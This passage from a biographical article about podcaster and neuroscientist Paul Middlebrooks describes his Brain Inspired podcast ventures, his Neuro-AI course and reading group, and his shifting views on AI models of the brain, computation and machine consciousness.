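He told listeners that *Brain Inspired* would stay the same, and the changes were mostly in how it reached people. He now introduces it as "powered by The Transmitter" and recommends articles from the site. The Transmitter publishes the episodes, with transcripts for at least some of them, and emails subscribers when a new one is out. The Transmitter probably brought him more readers and listeners among working neuroscientists, his intended audience from the start.

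It is hard to tell how much the partnership with The Transmitter helped Middlebrooks financially. The announced terms cover promotion and don't give a payment figure, although he regularly thanks The Transmitter for its support. He was still asking listeners to join Patreon in August 2025. He was already working at Carnegie Mellon when the partnership began, so it came too late to keep him out of the job market.

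### The Neuro-AI course

Middlebrooks's plan to earn an income also included an online course. *Neuro-AI: The Quest To Explain Intelligence* (Middlebrooks) has 23 recorded lessons in two modules, which students take at their own pace.

The first module has 10 lessons on artificial neural networks and the brain. It introduces the basic models and their history, then compares the networks with brains, and the networks' functions with human cognitive functions. The second module has 13 lessons on learning, including supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer), unsupervised learning (finding patterns without labels) and reinforcement learning. It also covers backpropagation, the standard method of training a network, which works backwards from an error to adjust each connection that contributed to it. Researchers have long disputed whether brains do anything similar,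 and the course includes a bonus interview about this with the neuroscientist Blake Richards. Other bonus interviews cover concept learning, how much biological detail a model needs, and a possible link between consciousness and a type of network that learns to generate realistic images.

The course contains no mathematics or coding, so it teaches people to understand the research rather than do it. Middlebrooks aims it at researchers and anyone curious. The students he lists include a medical undergraduate, a software engineer with 25 years' experience, a retired physicist and a 78-year-old who had worked in retail. Students get lifetime access and can email him questions, but there is no certificate or refund.

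It is unclear whether Middlebrooks still sells the course. On one undated version of the sales page, he invites people to join immediately. On another, he says enrolment has closed "for this round" and includes two live sessions, so he evidently sold the course in batches at some stage. In 2024 he told Hiott that he needed to "update it or get rid of it". He does not mention large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the listed topics, which would have been an obvious gap by 2024.

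He also made a shorter, free introduction, Brain Inspired's *Open Questions in Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*. People can watch its three videos after giving an email address. They cover what current AI lacks, what neuroscientists still can't explain about how brains produce behaviour and minds, and examples of research that draws on both fields. The series probably also served to advertise the course, since the closed version of the sales page shows that enrolment for both ended together.

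### The Discord community and the complexity group

The Discord community is an online chat forum where Patreon supporters can talk to one another and to Middlebrooks. In March 2025 he started a reading group on complexity science that was open to more people. Complexity science studies how systems with many interacting parts, such as brains, economies and ecosystems, come to behave as they do.

The idea came from an interview with David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity science. Krakauer had put together *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, a four-volume collection of work published between 1922 and 2000. Each paper has an introduction by an expert and notes in the margins. Middlebrooks bought the first volume, which contains about 20 papers, and planned to read it alone. He then decided it would be more fun to read it with others, and in Brain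 Inspired's *Quick Announcement* (2025) he invited listeners to join an email list, promising to go ahead if enough signed up.

Anyone may attend the meetings for free, and nobody has to buy the book. A volunteer introduces the paper, and Middlebrooks tries to bring in an expert or two. The group then discusses the paper's claims, its place in the history of the field, and its possible uses in the cognitive sciences or in the members' own work. He records the sessions for Patreon supporters.

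He soon had more than 100 sign-ups, from undergraduates to faculty members, and Brain Inspired described him as "cautiously optimistic" on an early version of the group's page. The first plan was to choose a paper every month or so and talk for about an hour. According to a later version of the page, the group read the papers in order and met every one or two weeks for 90 to 120 minutes. By 9 April 2025, five weeks after the announcement, the email list had about 325 people and the group had met twice. He told listeners that the second meeting had left him worn out but was a lot of fun.

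## Return to the laboratory and changed views on AI and the brain

When money ran short in Durango, Middlebrooks looked for work at universities, partly because deep learning was booming in neuroscience and he had spent years asking experts about it. He also considered moving into philosophy, but that would have meant another doctorate on a graduate student's stipend. He went to work with Eric Yttri, who studies how brains produce behaviour, at Carnegie Mellon. Hiott's notes for Love & Philosophy list his title as Special Faculty Research Associate. Middlebrooks told her that the university had to invent the title because of technicalities about his experience, and he calls the job a second postdoc.

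Middlebrooks was in Yttri's laboratory by 2024, though he didn't tell Hiott when he had started. In April 2025 he still referred to "my own Carnegie Mellon University". In Brain Inspired's *BI 231 Jaan Aru* (2026), released on 11 February, he talked about his current research on populations of neurons but didn't say where he was doing it. It is unclear whether he is still there in late 2026.

Middlebrooks went back partly for the income, but he also wanted to see whether what he had learned from his guests would change his science as well as his outlook. They had introduced him to machine-learning tools and to unfamiliar ways of thinking about the mind. One of these ways of thinking was process philosophy, which treats continuous change, rather than fixed things or states, as basic, and which he had to explain at his job interview. When Hiott asked whether his years of podcasting had given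 him a useful perspective, he said he thought so, but that his work would have to show it.

### From fixed trials to continuous behaviour

In the betting experiments, each monkey went through the same short sequence thousands of times, so Middlebrooks could line up the trials and average them. The data he described to Hiott came from a mouse's continuous behaviour. A mouse behaving naturally never does exactly the same thing twice, and no on-screen cue marks where one action ends and the next begins. The researcher has to work out what the mouse was doing from moment to moment before studying its neural activity.

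Middlebrooks spends most of his working day writing code to analyse such data, and he works in what neuroscientists call a state space. If he had recordings from 100 neurons, for example, he could count each one's spikes in every tenth of a second. The 100 counts from each tenth of a second would be the coordinates of one point in a space with 100 dimensions, and the point would trace a path as the neurons' activity changed. He describes these paths using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's present state shapes its next one.

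Nobody can picture 100 dimensions, so Middlebrooks makes plots with UMAP, an algorithm designed to reduce many dimensions to two or three while keeping similar states close together. In December 2024 he told Joe Monaco that these plots were pretty, "but they're not the solution". A cluster on such a plot shows that the neurons were in similar states at certain moments, but not what they contributed to the behaviour.

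He told Hiott that the data are messy by traditional standards, and that process philosophy has made him more comfortable with this. If perception and movement form one continuous flow, he has no reason to expect neat, separate states. That may be right, but the mess is weak evidence for the philosophy, because noisy recordings or a badly chosen analysis would also produce it. He didn't tell her about any findings.

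### Whether predicting the brain explains it

Middlebrooks started the podcast because he wanted to use AI to understand minds and brains. By 2024, he told Hiott, he had become "less enamored" with AI for that purpose, though he still thought it quite useful.

Part of the change concerns models in general. Earlier in his career, he assumed that anyone who could build a perfectly predictive model of a brain region understood that region. He now thinks this confuses the map with the territory. "You're not making the brain region, you're making a model," he said. (A sailor with good tables of past tides can predict the next one without knowing that the moon has anything to do with it.)

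The convolutional networks that first drew him to the subject are the hardest to reconcile with this view, because they predict activity in the visual cortex even though nobody trained them to imitate neurons. This suggests that the task itself pushes brains and networks towards similar solutions. Middlebrooks conceded to Hiott that although some of the resemblance is very superficial, some is "really awesome", and that predicting how a single neuron will respond several stages into the visual system is impressive.

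Aran Nayebi, who did his doctorate on such models in Dan Yamins's laboratory and now also works at Carnegie Mellon, defended the approach when Middlebrooks interviewed him in 2025. He doesn't think prediction alone is enough either. He pointed out that a researcher could fit a large model directly to recordings from the retina and predict new responses well even if nothing inside the model corresponded to the retina's cell types. He wants to compare what happens inside a network with the activity of whole populations of neurons. His doctoral work extended these comparisons beyond the monkey visual system to rodents and to other brain areas. Models of the mouse visual cortex, which doesn't seem to be specialised for sorting objects into categories, improved when researchers switched to training them without labels.

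Nayebi also wants to allow for natural differences between brains. Two animals of the same species respond somewhat differently to the same image, so a model that differs from one animal's brain may still match it at least as well as another animal's brain does. He proposes to include this allowance in an updated Turing test. The original test measures only whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, while his version would also compare the machine's internal activity with the brain's.

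This partly answers Middlebrooks, because a model is less likely to match the brain's internal activity by accident than to match its output. But this answer depends on having picked the right thing to compare. Nayebi said that he compares population activity because doing so has worked, not because a theory singles it out, and that other biological details might matter for some questions. A network could match the population activity and still leave out something essential in the cells.

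### Bodies and environments

Middlebrooks's other main concern is that most AI models leave out the continuous exchange between an animal and its surroundings, in which perception and movement change each other. He told Hiott that he feels intuitively that this matters but can't yet explain why.

Ecological psychology is one attempt to do so. It explains perception and action through an organism's interactions with its environment, not through internal representations. A standard example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player can reach the ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady rate, without calculating where it will land. Middlebrooks had just interviewed the developmental psychologist Karen Adolph, who discovered ecological psychology as a student and knew at once that it was right. He has never had an experience like that. He compared himself to a feather in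 the wind, because each new approach he learns about sways him.

He took some of these doubts to Monaco and Hwang's NeuroAI workshop in 2024. The organisers wanted researchers' views on what the BRAIN Initiative might do next. The first day mostly covered computational work, and the second covered bodies, medical uses and neuromorphic technology (hardware that imitates features of the brain). Middlebrooks was a discussant on the first day and helped wrap up the second. He was impressed by how often speakers brought up the importance of the body, even on the first day.

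Near the end, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow said that a great goal would be to record the strength of every synapse, the connections through which neurons influence one another. Middlebrooks objected that measuring something doesn't give you a theory of it. Others disagreed, and he was surprised that his point was controversial. Monaco, speaking for himself and not for the BRAIN Initiative, later gave him a more specific argument. He and Hwang had proposed that the brain's basic unit of computation is a loop of neurons that keeps its own activity going. If so, the exact strength of any one synapse hardly matters as long as the loop stays intact. Almost everything in a trained AI model depends on its connection strengths, so this would be a deep difference between brains and AI models. Monaco acknowledged that the proposal is speculative, and Middlebrooks noted that some researchers think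 synapses are more stable than Monaco was assuming.

Nayebi told Middlebrooks that an agent with a body is "the ultimate endpoint" of his own work, but he thinks many of the main conceptual problems, such as planning and adapting to new situations, can be solved first in purely digital agents. If Middlebrooks's intuition is right, this may be the wrong order, because an agent without a body might solve those problems in ways that no animal does. Middlebrooks has not yet offered a test that would settle the question.

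### Whether brains compute

In April 2026 Middlebrooks interviewed Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist in Paris, about his book *The Brain, in Theory*. In the Brain Inspired episode, *BI 235 Romain Brette* (2026), Middlebrooks told him that the book was "exactly where I am in many respects" and the closest thing to what he would want to write himself. Brette's arguments therefore give a good idea of how Middlebrooks's views have been changing, although Middlebrooks didn't endorse all of them.

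One of Brette's arguments concerns information and representation. A researcher sees that a neuron fires more when a certain stimulus appears, and concludes that the neuron contains information about the stimulus. Brette replies that information is a relation between the stimulus and the firing, and that the researcher can see both, while another neuron receives only the spikes. The commentary on the betting study had raised a similar problem about the SEF signal.

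Brette's case against computation starts from time. A digital clock computes only a count, and the same computation could count cells. To tell the time, the clock also needs a physical part that ticks at the right rate, which isn't part of the computation. Middlebrooks had reached a similar view in a conversation with the philosopher Luis Favela, who asked him to define computation. Middlebrooks struggled, but one feature he settled on was that a computation has steps in a certain order and no timing of its own. An animal's movements, by contrast, can fail if their timing is wrong.

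Brette then argues that computation needs stable symbols. People who do a sum on paper write down intermediate results, which must stay unchanged until needed. Engineers had to work hard to get the same stability from electricity, building circuits that settle into one of two states and pass on a signal only after settling. Neurons never settle like this, and they constantly affect one another.

Middlebrooks was tempted to reply that treating the brain as a computer is a useful approximation. He also raised the view of the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who accepts that computation needs stable storage but concludes that the brain must have some that researchers haven't yet found, perhaps in molecules. Gallistel reasons that an animal that finds its way home by keeping track of its own movements seems to need a stored running total.

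Brette answered that stable patterns can arise within something that is always changing. Half of the proteins in a mouse's hippocampus are replaced in about a week, yet the neurons survive. A brain could use such patterns to carry out computations without being entirely a computer. This reply is plausible, but it makes his conclusion more modest because it leaves open how much of what brains do is computation. Many neuroscientists also use "compute" loosely, for any orderly way of turning inputs into outputs, and his argument hardly applies to that usage.

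Jaan Aru, a neuroscientist at the University of Tartu in Estonia, had suggested a compromise two months earlier. He thinks brains do compute, but in a way that nobody can separate from living tissue, because the tissue is partly the algorithm. Middlebrooks agreed with this description but wasn't sure how to explain it. He compared the brain to an engine, where burning fuel does useful work only because the cylinder walls confine it. He suggested that the physical constraints in a brain may do more to shape its activity than the signals passing through it. He also said he doubts the brain implements algorithms at all, and that most colleagues wouldn't even consider the idea.

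He has spent much of 2026 on this dispute, with guests on several sides. In the episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, for example, Jaeger argued that judgement, creativity and feelings are not computational. In September, Daniel Levenstein argued that Neuro-AI is a powerful way to understand the brain, and Dehghani's episode on computation followed in November.

Middlebrooks still takes a computational approach in his own work. He told Hiott that "nothing so far" had changed in how he does science, only his outlook and some of his interpretations. He and his colleagues still talk about states and representations and ask how the motor cortex computes behaviour. He said this was partly because "one must publish" and partly because the terms help. He also thinks two explanations that seem to contradict each other can both be valid, which makes it easier to keep using a vocabulary he distrusts.

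More than a year later, he was still counting spikes. He told Aru that he enjoyed it but often felt he was "looking under the light for the keys", because spikes are what neuroscientists know how to measure. He would rather study how processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, affect one another. But he said that researchers lack the concepts and mathematics for this, and that every experimenter still has to choose a scale to measure.

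### Machine consciousness and AI risk

In the same conversation, in February 2026, Middlebrooks discussed whether AI could be conscious. Aru puts the probability that today's large language models are conscious near zero. Middlebrooks said he shared this intuition but knew he was "being a bad scientist" because it was a bias. His basic intuition had been that artificial systems can't be conscious at all. He hesitates because whenever neuroscientists name something that machines lack, AI researchers can offer to add it, and he doesn't know at what point he would accept that the result was conscious.

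Aru argues that a conscious machine is possible in principle but would have to be physically much more like a brain, with processes at many scales constraining one another. Middlebrooks shares his interest in those interactions but said his main goal is to understand consciousness, whether or not that would let anyone build it.

He also told Aru that his current sense is that intelligence and consciousness are "completely orthogonal", meaning that a system could have a lot of one and none of the other. He called it "incredibly naive" to think that AI will become conscious simply by becoming more intelligent. If he is right, AI's growing abilities are not evidence for or against its being conscious, so his near-zero estimate has to rest on the biological differences. He hasn't settled which of those differences matter.

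He seems to have said little about artificial general intelligence, AI risk or alignment.
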